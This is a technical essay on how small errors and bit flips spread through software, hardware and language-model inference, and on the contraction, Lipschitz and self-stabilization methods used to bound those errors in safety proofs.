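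Some programs are even designed to give very different outputs for similar inputs. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string. Cryptographers design these functions so that flipping one bit of the file flips each bit of the output with a probability of about one half. The standard function SHA-256 has 256 output bits, so two files that differ in a single bit have hashes that differ in about 128 bits, and nearly always in 100 to 156. A program that checks a download against the hash of one file will therefore accept that file and reject the other.

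A one-bit error can also do great damage by accident. On 20 July 2008, Amazon's S3 storage service failed for about eight hours (Claburn 2008, *Amazon S3 Crash Raises Doubts Among Cloud Customers*). Data Center Knowledge quotes Amazon's explanation that a handful of messages between servers each had a single corrupted bit, which left the message "still intelligible" but made its information about the system's state wrong. *Root Cause* (2008), a post on All Things Distributed by Amazon's chief technology officer, adds that the servers spread these messages by "gossip", in which each server passes on what it has received to others.

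### Branching

Programs constantly compare numbers and do different things depending on the result. Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, use a very small example:

$$y = \begin{cases} x + 2 & \text{if } x \le 2,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $x$ is exactly 2, the program returns 4. If rounding or an imperfect sensor has raised the stored value to $2+u$, for some tiny $u$, the program takes the other branch and returns $2+u$. An error of $u$ in the input has become an error of almost 2 in the output.

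This happens only when the true $x$ is below the threshold by at most $u$. If $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, the probability is $u/2$. Arithmetic that is a thousand times more precise makes the wrong branch a thousand times rarer, but the jump is still 2 when it occurs.

According to Goubault and Putot, existing analyses of rounding error assumed that a program with rounding takes the same branches as one with exact arithmetic. For this program, such an analysis gives an error of about $u$, which is wrong near the threshold. Their own analysis adds a term for the jump at each test and identifies which inputs can trigger it. As a real case of a dangerous discontinuity, they cite an F-22 fighter that almost crashed in 2007 after crossing the international date line, because of how its software handled dates.

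The contraction condition cannot detect such jumps, because it looks only at derivatives. Halve the slope of both branches and apply the rule repeatedly:

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} 0.5x_k + 2 & \text{if } x_k \le 2,\\ 0.5x_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The derivative is 0.5 everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Two copies that start at 2 and 2.001 move to 3 and 1.0005, and from then on they take opposite branches. Both end up alternating between $4/3$ and $8/3$, but out of step, so the gap between them settles at $4/3$. The proof of contraction joined two states by a curve and showed that every piece of the curve shrinks. Every piece shrinks here too, but the threshold test splits the curve in two, and the two parts move apart.

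A file size limit is also a test. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, duplicated entries in a file and doubled its size (Cloudflare, 2025). The company's systems then sent the file to every machine in its network. The software that used the file failed because the doubled file exceeded its size limit (Cloudflare, quoted in Willison, 2025). Sites that relied on the network showed error pages, although no attacker was involved.

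### Language models at temperature zero

The best-measured case of branching in AI systems is how a language model chooses words. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for each possible next token and, at a setting called temperature zero, always picks the token with the highest score. The calculation of the scores is mostly smooth, but picking the highest is a discrete comparison, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next.

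The same prompt can produce different text only because computer arithmetic is inexact. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

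Thinking Machines found that a model's answers to the same prompt can differ because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order of the additions. People often attribute the differences instead to parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. When the company's engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, fixing the order raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

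Other researchers changed different parts of the set-up, always at temperature zero. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared prompts run alone with the same prompts in batches of four. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched between BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of graphics processor (GPU).

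| What changed | Share of prompts with different text |
|---|---|
| Processors and batch size, 12 combinations | over 90% (one model, one maths test) |
| Batch of four instead of one | 69% within 128 tokens |
| BF16 or FP16 | 49–100%, depending on model and test |
| Type of GPU | 31–100%, depending on model and test |

More precise arithmetic helps a great deal. Yuan and colleagues reduced the share in the first row to 2.2% by using 32-bit numbers. But Cooper and colleagues show why extra precision doesn't fully solve the problem. The chosen token can flip only if the rounding difference changes the gap between the top two scores by more than the size of the gap. Across the 2.6 million tokens they measured, the share with a gap below a small value $s$ is proportional to $s$, at roughly $0.06s$ to $0.17s$. Near-ties therefore exist at every scale, and ten times the precision reduces flips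 only tenfold.

To estimate the effect, we take $0.1s$ as the share. With 16-bit numbers, changing the GPU typically shifts the gap by 0.063. Only half of these shifts are towards the second token, so the chance of a flip is about $0.1 \times 0.063/2 \approx 0.003$ per token, and the chance of at least one flip in a 1,000-token answer is about 96%. With 32-bit numbers, the typical shift between two of the GPU types is 0.000018. The chance of at least one flip is about 0.1% over 1,000 tokens, but 59% over a million, which an AI agent could write during a long task.

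The alternative is to remove the rounding difference. Cooper and colleagues made all three GPUs add numbers in the same order in the part of the network that does most of the arithmetic. When they tested three models on four sets of problems, the text differed between GPUs on only one problem, because of a part of the network they had not changed.

The calculation inside the network is also less smooth than its formulas suggest. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's input by amounts comparable to rounding errors. Most of these changes had no effect on the network's final internal state, but a few caused sudden jumps. A tiny change either disappeared or grew rapidly in the early layers. When two tokens were nearly tied, neighbouring points on a very fine grid of inputs gave different top tokens about 16% of the time.

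A language model can damp rounding errors, however, when its output is fed back in a loop that settles down. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) replaced the choice of a token with a weighted average of all possible tokens and fed that back into the model. Depending on the settings, the loop was either chaotic or settled into repeating text. Changing only how requests were grouped, which changes the rounding, altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Ordinary generation is a different system, though, because it makes discrete choices and its text keeps growing.

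Text can also change without getting worse. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) reports flips of this kind that spread through the rest of an answer, with no systematic change in quality. The two birthplaces given for Feynman are both correct, since Queens is part of New York City. A claim about a model's average accuracy could therefore still hold despite these differences. But tests on one type of GPU could not establish that an agent will never issue a particular command, because on another type the agent may write something else from the first near-tie onwards.

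### Memory

A program that controls access to a building has to store whether someone's permission is still valid. A contracting system can't do this for long, because the effect of its starting state fades. If we started the cooled tank 20 degrees warmer to mean "yes", the difference would soon be too small to read. The insulated tank would keep the difference forever, but it would also keep the effect of every past error.

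A reliable memory needs at least two resting states, each of which corrects small errors. The system $\dot{x} = x - x^3$ from an earlier example has two such states, at 1 and $-1$, so it can store a bit as the sign of $x$. Its Jacobian, $1 - 3x^2$, is $-2$ at both resting states, so small differences near them shrink. A steady push of less than about 0.385 can't move the state from 1 to $-1$, but a larger one can, which makes it possible to write a new bit. At $x = 0$, however, the Jacobian is $+1$, and states on either side of zero move apart.

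Every continuous system with two such resting states has a boundary like this. If a start leads to one of the resting states, all starts close enough to it lead to the same one. On a line of starts from $-1$ to 1, let $p$ be the first that does not lead to $-1$. It can't lead to 1, because then the starts just before it would also lead to 1, and they lead to $-1$. So starts arbitrarily close to $p$ lead to $-1$, while $p$ itself does not.

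Researchers who study *recurrent neural networks*, which update an internal state with every new input, have several names for this loss of memory. *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) sets out how they are related. A network has *state forgetting* if two copies with different starting states and the same inputs converge. It has *input forgetting* if input sequences that differ only in the distant past lead to nearly the same state. It has *fading memory* if its present state depends continuously on the whole history of inputs, under a notion of continuity that gives old inputs little weight. Earlier work derived all these properties by assuming some form of contraction, so it was unclear which of them imply the others without that assumption.

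Forgetting is useful for predicting the weather or tracking an aircraft, because old data are a poor guide to a changing situation. But in the access program, an administrator's cancellation of someone's permission must count as much after a year as after a minute. Unless its inputs kept repeating the cancellation, a contracting program would eventually treat that person the same as someone whose permission was never cancelled.

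### Timing

Suppose two identical balls are dropped from the same height, a hundredth of a second apart, and each hits the floor at 10 metres per second and rebounds at 8. For a hundredth of a second, one ball is moving up at 8 metres per second while the other is still coming down at about 10, so their velocities differ by about 18 metres per second. Their heights never differ by more than about 10 centimetres. Dropping the balls closer together in time shortens the period when their velocities differ this much, but doesn't make the difference smaller.

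Systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps are called *hybrid systems*, and they include most machines controlled by software. Li and Sanfelice give a simple example in *On Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Incremental Stability of Hybrid Systems*, a timer that counts from 0 to 1 second and resets. If one timer is 0.2 seconds ahead of another, their readings differ by 0.2 most of the time, but they differ by 0.8 after the leading timer resets and before the other does.

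Li and Sanfelice deal with these peaks by comparing the graphs of two trajectories instead of their states at the same instant. Two trajectories are $\varepsilon$-close if, for every moment of either one, the other has a state that is

- within $\varepsilon$ of the first one's state,
- reached within $\varepsilon$ of the same time, and
- reached after the same number of jumps.

By this measure, the two timers are never more than 0.2 apart. They don't converge, but two trajectories of a system do if the system contracts between jumps and the mismatch around each jump does not grow. The theorem also requires a minimum time between jumps. That excludes an idealised bouncing ball, which makes infinitely many ever smaller bounces before it comes to rest.

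Biemond, Postoyan and colleagues (2018), in *Incremental Stability of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, found that a definition of incremental stability based on both time and the number of jumps can be too strict. If convergence has to be uniform in both together, only systems that never jump, or only jump, can satisfy it. They therefore propose two weaker definitions. *Flow incremental stability* compares states at nearly the same time and lets the number of jumps differ, which suits machines whose parts collide. *Jump incremental stability* compares states after the same number of jumps and lets the times differ, and the bouncing ball has this property. They also allow the distance between two different states to be zero, so an engineer could treat a ball's states just before and just after a bounce as the same.

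Both kinds of definition work only when the two trajectories go through matching events. If one ball just clears a ledge and the other hits it, no small shift in time makes their trajectories agree. In software, a small delay can change the order of two events. Suppose an account contains £100 when a deposit of £50 and a withdrawal of £120 arrive within a millisecond of each other. If the deposit comes first, the bank pays out and £30 remains. If the withdrawal comes first, the bank refuses it and the account ends with £150.

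A timing difference that is small under the new distance can also be dangerous. Two traffic lights that change 0.2 seconds apart are close by this measure, but if they control crossing roads, both could be green for those 0.2 seconds. As with the robot arms that take turns in the same space, an engineer has to check whether the specification allows such a shift.

### Can a different metric save contraction?

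All these failures depend on how we measure distance, so the problem could be that we have chosen the wrong metric. Czesław Bessaga's 1959 converse of Banach's theorem supports this objection, and the survey *Fixed points and completeness in metric and in generalized metric spaces* (2015) gives its conditions. If neither a rule $f$ nor any number of repetitions of $f$ has more than one fixed point, then for every $a$ between 0 and 1 there is a metric in which $f$ multiplies all distances by at most $a$.

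For a program that always ends in the same final state, we can write down such a metric. Let $h(x)$ be the number of steps from state $x$ to the end, and define the distance between two different states as

$$d(x,y) = 2^{\max(h(x),\,h(y))}.$$

Each step reduces the larger of the two numbers by one, which halves the distance, or makes it zero if the two states become the same. The program therefore contracts with $a = 1/2$, however many tests it contains. The distance satisfies the triangle inequality because, among any three states, the one furthest from the end determines two of the three distances.

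Suppose the program controls an infusion pump, which delivers a drug to a patient and then switches itself off. Two states three steps from the end are 8 apart, even if one delivers the right dose and the other ten times as much. Two states ten steps from the end are 1,024 apart, even if they differ only in the brightness of the display. This metric measures how long the pump will keep running, regardless of the danger to the patient.

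Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017), in *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness*, raise the same objection for numerical algorithms, that Bessaga's metric might have no relation to the one we care about. They describe a 1967 theorem by Philip Meyers that, under stronger conditions, gives a metric *topologically equivalent* to the original, meaning that the same sequences converge in both. They also prove a version whose metric gives an upper bound on how many steps an algorithm needs to get close to its answer in the original metric.

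These improvements are valuable for continuous problems but add almost nothing for software. With finitely many states, a sequence converges only if it eventually stops changing, so all metrics are topologically equivalent, including the one for the pump. We can use a limit on the number of steps to work out when the pump will be off, but not how much of the drug it will have delivered by then.

Bessaga's conditions also exclude any program with two resting states, and so any program with a lasting memory. And the theorem covers only a single fixed rule, whereas most programs respond to inputs. Suppose a radio has volume levels 0, 1 and 2. Pressing "up" repeatedly takes it to 2 from any level, and pressing "down" repeatedly takes it to 0, so each button has a metric in which it contracts. But if someone alternates the buttons, starting with "up", a radio that starts at 0 moves between 0 and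 1, and one that starts at 1 moves between 1 and 2. They always stay one level apart, so no single metric works for both buttons.

Even where a suitable metric exists, we must also use it to measure the model error $D$ in the robustness bound $D/(1-a)$. Suppose a single wrong bit moves the pump to a different state that is also ten steps from the end. This error has size 1,024 in the new metric, so the bound allows a gap of 2,048. States within ten steps of the end are at most 1,024 apart, so the bound rules out none of them, including the state that delivers ten times the dose.

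## What limits the spread of errors in discrete systems?

### Circuits that restore their signals

Software seldom contracts in a useful metric, but the circuits that run it do, at least near the voltages that stand for 0 and 1. A logic gate receives voltages and produces a voltage, and the designers of each family of chips fix four levels for it. For TTL, an older family, Fiveable's *noise margin* gives these:

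| Level | Volts |
|---|---|
| Highest output a gate may send as 0 | 0.4 |
| Highest input a gate must accept as 0 | 0.8 |
| Lowest input a gate must accept as 1 | 2.0 |
| Lowest output a gate may send as 1 | 2.4 |

A gate outputs a 0 as 0.4 volts or less. If the wire adds up to 0.4 volts of noise, the next gate receives at most 0.8 volts, treats it as a 0, and again outputs 0.4 volts or less. This 0.4-volt allowance is the *noise margin*, and a 1 has the same margin in the other direction. Noise cannot build up along a chain of gates because, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, each gate's output is slightly better than its input. In a chain of amplifiers that copied their inputs exactly, noise of 0.01 volts per stage could use up the margin in 40 stages.

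This is contraction with a disturbance. If each gate passes on at most a fifth of any deviation and each wire adds at most 0.1 volts, no input is off by more than $0.1/(1-0.2) = 0.125$ volts. The bit itself has no error. Comparing a number with a threshold turned tiny errors into large ones in the previous section, but here it removes them because the voltages stay away from the threshold.

A signal that changes from 0 to 1 has to cross the gap between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1. When the input of a gate that copies its signal rises from 0.8 to 2.0 volts, the output must rise from at most 0.4 to at least 2.4 volts. The output changes by at least 2 volts while the input changes by 1.2, so somewhere in the gap the gate magnifies differences by a factor of at least 1.67. More generally, a device whose gain never exceeds one cannot have noise margins, according to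 an exercise in MIT's *The digital abstraction*.

A memory circuit that samples a signal in mid-change can stay near a balance point between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time, which engineers call *metastability*. The circuit moves away from this point exponentially fast, so the chance that it still has not settled falls exponentially with time. After 30 times the circuit's time constant, that chance is about one in ten trillion.

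Random noise has no largest value, so no margin prevents every error. Suppose a chip has a billion gates that each switch a billion times a second, with independent, normally distributed noise each time. A margin of eight standard deviations would allow about 600 wrong bits a second, and a margin of ten would allow about one every 1.5 days.

### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory restores every bit regularly, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. Between restorations, small disturbances add up as they do in an accumulator. If their sum exceeds the margin before the next restoration, the circuit writes back the wrong value.

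*Rowhammer* is one such disturbance. When a program rapidly opens and closes one row of memory tens of thousands of times, bits can flip in neighbouring rows that the program never touched. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that the first detailed study, in 2014, found the fault in more than 80% of the memory modules it tested from the three major manufacturers. The problem has worsened as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly, and without countermeasures, opening a row about 10,000 times can now be enough to flip bits.

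In the usual digital model, reading one row of memory leaves every other row unchanged. A verifier can correctly prove in that model that one program cannot alter another's data, but the conclusion is false on vulnerable hardware. *RowHammer* (2016) argues that an operating system cannot isolate programs by itself, and that every level of the machine has to be secure.

Adding physical detail to the model does not automatically solve this. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) found that, when the rows on both sides of a victim row were active, the best earlier model of the device physics produced only flips from 1 to 0. Real chips also flip bits from 0 to 1, and those flips begin after fewer activations. The paper's simulations reproduced both kinds once they included the unequal distances from the two neighbouring rows to the cell and the uneven spread of defects that trap charge.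 A safety proof based on the earlier model would have left out the flips that occur first.

The damage from a flipped bit depends on what the bit represents. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of a graphics processor that held the weights of image-recognition networks. Each 16-bit weight had one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. One of the networks, ResNet50, normally labelled 80.26% of test images correctly.

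| Flipped bit | Change in the weight's size | Lowest accuracy in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit, first location | multiplied by 65,536 | 0.08% |
| Highest exponent bit, second location | multiplied by 65,536 | 0.02% |
| A middle digit | up to 6% | 80.24% |
| The last digit | up to 0.1% | 80.24% |

Random guessing among the 1,000 possible labels would be right 0.1% of the time. The network can tolerate a slightly wrong weight, but the first kind of flip turns a weight of 0.05 into about 3,277. The table gives the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but on average eight attempts were enough to eliminate almost all of a network's accuracy. The study found no flips in the other two types of graphics processor it tested.

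Error correction was switched off in these tests. Lin and colleagues found that switching it on would have repaired every flip they saw, but would also have slowed the networks by up to 10%. An error-correcting code adds extra bits so that valid words are far apart, which gives stored data a noise margin. In a common design, any two valid words differ in at least four bits. A word with one wrong bit differs from the original in one bit and from any other valid word in at least three, so the circuit can repair it. A word with two wrong bits may be equally close to several valid words, so the circuit can only report an error. A word with three wrong bits may be one bit away from a different valid word, in which case the circuit changes it to that incorrect word.

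In August 2026 a team that included the same three researchers exceeded this margin. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that they recorded 387 double errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, and two triple errors that it silently changed to a wrong value.

### Networks of switches

An error in one bit of a calculation can spread to other bits that depend on it. In 1969 the biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed a model of genes that switch one another on and off, and the same model shows when such errors spread. A *random Boolean network* has $N$ nodes, each 0 or 1. Each node has $K$ randomly chosen input nodes and a table that gives its next value for every combination of their values. Each table entry is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the connections and tables then stay fixed.

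Suppose two copies of a large network differ in one node. The network has $NK$ connections, so on average $K$ nodes read the wrong one. Each of these looks up a different entry in its table from its counterpart in the other copy. The two entries are independent, and they differ if the first is 1 and the second 0 or the other way round, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. After one step, the average number of wrong nodes is therefore

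$$s = 2Kp(1-p).$$

While errors are rare, each one starts its own spread, and the average after $k$ steps is $s^k$.

| $K$ | $p$ | $s$ | Average number of wrong nodes after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 58 |

With $K = 3$ and $p = 0.5$, the average number of errors grows, but about 42% of single errors still die out by chance in the first few steps. With $K = 2$ and $p = 0.5$, the average stays at 1 because most errors vanish and a few spread widely.

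The physicists Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau worked out in 1986 what happens when errors are no longer rare. If a fraction $x$ of the nodes differ, a node receives identical inputs in both copies with probability $(1-x)^K$. The next fraction is therefore

$$x' = 2p(1-p)\left[1-(1-x)^K\right].$$

For $K = 3$ and $p = 0.5$, the fraction settles at $(3-\sqrt5)/2$, so about 38% of the nodes end up different, however small the first error was. For $K = 2$ and $p = 0.5$, the formula becomes $x' = x - x^2/2$. A difference of 10% then shrinks, but slowly, and 1.6% of the nodes still differ after 100 steps. (The calculation treats the wiring and tables as freshly drawn at each step. This is a good approximation for large random networks, but a particular network can behave differently.)

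When $s$ is below one, the errors caused by repeated faults also stay limited. If faults flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the nodes at every step, the average fraction of wrong nodes stays below $\varepsilon/(1-s)$, which has the same form as the bound $D/(1-a)$ for the cooled tank. With $s = 0.54$ and one fault per thousand nodes per step, on average at most about two nodes in a thousand are wrong at any time.

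This guarantee is an average over networks and states. In a 1986 book on discrete iterations, the French mathematician François Robert gave an exact, worst-case condition for Boolean contraction. He tracked which nodes were wrong, not just how many. In his analysis, an arrow runs from node $j$ to node $i$ if there is any state in which changing $j$ alone changes the next value of $i$. The network is a contraction exactly when these arrows form no loops. Errors can travel only along arrows, so without loops every error disappears within $N$ steps, and all starting states lead to the same final state. A loop in a continuous network can have any positive gain, but an arrow between switches is either present or absent, so a Boolean network can't have a weak loop.

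Robert's condition is much stricter than $s < 1$. In a network with $K = 3$ and $p = 0.9$, a single error dies out on average. But each node has about 1.64 inputs that matter in at least one state, and a large random network with more than one such input per node almost certainly contains loops. A network with a loop can still bring every starting state to the same final state. For example, suppose the first of two switches becomes 1 only if both are 1 now, and the second always becomes 0. The first depends on itself, which is a loop, yet both switches are 0 after two steps whatever their starting values.

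For a safety case, the choice between these conditions depends on what causes the errors. A condition on the average may be enough for random faults in a large network of similar parts, but the graphics-processor results show that it offers little protection against someone who can choose which bit to flip.

### Programs with continuous results

The structure of a program often limits how far an error can spread. In 2010 Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman published a method for proving that a program's result changes continuously with its input. Their rule for branches requires each branch to be continuous, and both to give the same result wherever the test can switch from one to the other. A program that returns $-x$ if $x$ is negative and $x$ otherwise satisfies this rule, because both branches give 0 at the boundary. The example by Goubault and Putot in the previous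 section fails because its branches give 4 and 2 at the threshold.

Continuity alone does not limit how much a small error can grow, as the square-root gain showed earlier. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore then proved a stronger property, that the program is *Lipschitz*, meaning its output never changes by more than a fixed factor $k$ times the change in its input. When one program feeds another, their factors multiply, as gains do along a chain.

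A program can have this property even if its internal steps are erratic. Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi (2012), in *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs*, give the example of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a network, such as towns joined by roads. A tiny change in one road's length can make the algorithm visit towns in a completely different order, but the shortest distance hardly changes. With ten towns, no shortest path uses more than nine roads. If every road's length is wrong by up to 0.1 kilometres, the length of any path with nine or fewer roads is wrong by at most 0.9 kilometres, and so is the shortest distance.

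But a small error can change the output completely if the same algorithm returns the route instead of its length. Suppose one route is 10 kilometres long and another 10.1. Adding 0.2 kilometres to the first changes the shortest distance by only 0.1, but sends the driver along the second route. A proof about distances doesn't show that this route is safe, and it may cross a bridge that cannot carry the lorry.

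Some useful programs are not continuous at all. Gazeau and colleagues describe one that looks for an answer by trying 0, $e$, $2e$ and so on until it has gone far enough. Its output jumps by $e$ when the input crosses certain values, yet it is always within $e$ of the true answer. They therefore allow a fixed slack $\varepsilon$:

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le k|x-y| + \varepsilon.$$

The slack also accounts for rounding. Dividing by 16 shrinks every difference to 1/16 of its size, but if the computer then rounds down to a whole number of units, two inputs one unit apart can give outputs one unit apart. Without slack, $k$ would have to rise to 1, but a slack of one unit lets it stay at 1/16.

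If such a program runs repeatedly with $k < 1$ and a fresh error of at most $D$ each time, the slack simply adds to the error, and the gap stays below

$$\frac{D+\varepsilon}{1-k}$$

if there was no gap at the start. This gives a bound for the repeated rule in the previous section, whose two branches both halved differences but whose threshold pushed trajectories apart. It has $k = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, so with no fresh errors a gap that starts below 4 stays below 4. The actual gap in the example settled at $4/3$. Whether 4 is small enough depends on the specification, but unlike the growing gaps in a chaotic system, it does not get worse over time.

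Proofs of this kind still take work. Gazeau and colleagues had to do the hardest part by hand when they proved such a bound for a method that calculators use to compute cosines. In this method, a small change in the angle can reverse many of the steps.

### Robustness of machines that read and write text

For text, Lipschitz continuity needs a distance between strings. Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, study machines that read a string letter by letter, write another string and have only finitely many internal states. They call such a machine $K$-robust if changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most $K$ times as much. (This $K$ is unrelated to the number of inputs in a Boolean network.)

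In one example, two machines each receive the inputs *aaaa…* and *baaa…*, which differ only in the first letter. The first machine's outputs differ in every position, because its state records the first letter and determines everything it writes afterwards. The number of differences grows with the length of the input, so the machine is not robust for any $K$. The second machine's outputs differ only in the first position, so it is 1-robust.

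No algorithm can decide $K$-robustness for every machine of this type, or even for every deterministic one. Henzinger and colleagues prove that $K$-robustness is decidable in polynomial time if the output never gets more than a fixed number of letters ahead of or behind the input and simple automata can compute the distances. The result covers *Mealy machines*, which write exactly one letter for each letter they read.

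For a Mealy machine, with errors measured by the number of differing letters, the test runs two copies side by side on two inputs. At each step, it adds $K$ to a score if the input letters differ and subtracts 1 if the output letters differ. The machine fails exactly when some pair of inputs makes the score negative, and a standard path-finding algorithm can look for such a pair. If the two copies can reach a loop in which their inputs agree and their outputs differ, repeating the loop lowers the score without limit, so no $K$ works.

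This test checks pairs of states. A machine with 1,000 states has a million pairs, which is manageable, but a program with eight bytes of memory can have $2^{64}$ states and $2^{128}$ pairs, so an engineer would first need a much smaller model of it. For machines that can produce several outputs for the same input, the problem is undecidable in general, even if they write one letter at a time.

### Measuring only the properties that matter

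Most changes to a program's data are irrelevant to any given specification. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, therefore compare properties of the data instead of the data themselves. Let $\eta(x)$ be the property of the input that matters and $\rho(f(x))$ the property of the output that matters. A program $f$ is abstractly Lipschitz if, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

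$$\delta_{\text{out}}\big(\rho(f(x)),\rho(f(y))\big) \le k\,\delta_{\text{in}}\big(\eta(x),\eta(y)\big),$$

where $\delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\delta_{\text{out}}$ measure distance. These measures can be looser than a metric and need not be symmetric, for example.

The paper's example is a malware detector that counts the occurrences of a suspicious byte in a file and reports only a range, such as 0–9 or 10–19. The input property is the file's bytes, ignoring their order. Shuffling the bytes has no effect, and editing one byte moves the reported range by at most one place, or 10 units, so the detector passes with $k = 10$. If the input property were the file's length, the detector would fail for every $k$. A file of ten suspicious bytes and a file of ten harmless ones have the same length, so the input distance is zero, but the detector reports 10–19 for the first and 0–9 for the second.

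The properties here play the role of the coarse variables in a world model. Suppose we use the coarse variables for both $\eta$ and $\rho$, and only identical properties have a distance of zero. Then two states that agree in their coarse variables must still agree in them after the program runs. This is a severe requirement, because it means the fine variables cannot affect the next coarse state. If it is met, Campion and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, an analysis that follows only the chosen property loses no precision about it.

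Their proof system includes that of Chaudhuri and colleagues as the case where the property is the whole of the data. It also shows where proofs about parts can fail to combine. For example, a proof about the length of one program's output file can't be combined with a proof about the next program that depends on the file's contents. The engineer must separately prove that each property is compatible with the next.

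### Recovery from any state

In 1974 Dijkstra proposed an alternative to limiting the spread of an error, which is to let it spread but ensure that the system eventually recovers. He called a system *self-stabilizing* if, from any state, it reaches a *legitimate* state after finitely many steps and then stays in legitimate states.

In one of his examples, machines in a ring take turns. Each of the $n$ machines holds a whole number from 0 to $n-1$ and can read the number held by the machine before it.

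- Machine 0 may act when its number equals that of the last machine. It then adds 1 to its own number, going back to 0 after $n-1$.
- Every other machine may act when its number differs from that of the machine before it. It then copies that number.

A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may act. If five machines all hold 0, only machine 0 may act. It changes its number to 1, the others copy the 1 in turn, and then machine 0 may act again.

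Suppose all five machines hold 0 and a fault changes one of them to 2, giving 0, 0, 2, 0, 0. Three machines may now act: machine 0, the faulty one and the one after it. If the last two machines copy the 2 in turn, the ring holds 0, 0, 2, 2, 2. The wrong number has spread to three machines, but only one machine may act, so the state is legitimate again.

The ring also always recovers from any other state. Some machine can always act, because if none of the others can, all the numbers are equal and machine 0 can. The other machines can make only a limited number of copies before machine 0 must act again, so machine 0 keeps counting. The other $n-1$ machines hold at most $n-1$ different numbers, so at least one of the $n$ possible numbers is missing among them. When machine 0 reaches a missing number, it cannot act again until the last machine holds that number too. By then, every other machine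 has copied it, and the ring is in a legitimate state. Recovery takes at most on the order of $n^2$ steps.

This resembles contraction towards a set, with the number of steps still needed as the distance. But the legitimate state that the ring recovers may differ from the one it would have reached without the fault. Any legitimate state is enough for taking turns. But if a fault changes "permission cancelled" to "permission valid" in a program that controls access to a building, both values are legitimate, so nothing triggers a correction. The program needs another copy of the right value to restore it. The guarantee also assumes that the fault damages only the data, not the machines' instructions.

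Self-stabilization does not guarantee safety until recovery is complete. If the machines are robot arms that share a workspace, three of them could move into it at once. The arms cannot wait for recovery to finish, because each can read only its own number and its neighbour's, and so cannot determine whether the whole ring is in a legitimate state. A safety proof must therefore rely on separate protection, such as a mechanical barrier, or show that nothing can go badly wrong before recovery is complete.

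Contraction in the physical system can help prove that repeated software faults keep the error within a given margin. Suppose self-stabilizing software controls a heater in the cooled tank and recovers within a minute of any fault. If the heater can warm the tank by at most 0.3 degrees a minute, one fault adds at most 0.3 degrees, which is within a margin of half a degree. The tank then loses a tenth of the excess each minute. With a fault every ten minutes, the excess never exceeds $0.3/(1-0.9^{10}) \approx 0.46$ degrees. With a fault every five minutes, the bound rises to 0.73 degrees, which is above the margin, so the proof fails even though the software recovers from every fault.

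## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics do not contract?

Contraction in the tank helped keep the heater's faults within the margin. Without contraction, small differences may persist or grow, but they do not always have to shrink for a system to be proved safe. Many specifications require only that the system stay out of some harmful region.

### Staying inside a set

Take the earlier system with two resting states, and add a push $d$ that can vary over time but never exceeds 0.5 in size:

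$$\dot{x} = x - x^3 + d.$$

Copies that start on opposite sides of zero can still end up far apart. But at $x = 1.2$ the first two terms add up to $-0.528$, so the state moves down even under the strongest upward push. By symmetry, it moves up at $-1.2$. A state that starts between $-1.2$ and $1.2$ therefore stays there, because it would have to pass through one of these end points to get out.

This interval is *robustly invariant* for disturbances up to 0.5, meaning that a system that starts in it stays in it under any such disturbance. To prove robust invariance for a continuous system, an engineer can describe the set as all states with $V(x) \le c$, for some smooth function $V$, and show that $V$ is decreasing wherever $V(x) = c$, for every allowed disturbance. This check covers only the boundary, so trajectories can still move apart by any distance that fits inside the set.

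For a system that moves in steps, the engineer has to check every state in the set, because the system could jump over the boundary. The check needs no metric, so it suits software. In the earlier bank example, the balance never falls below zero, whichever order the deposit and the withdrawal arrive in, because the bank refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance.

### A chaotic system in a ball

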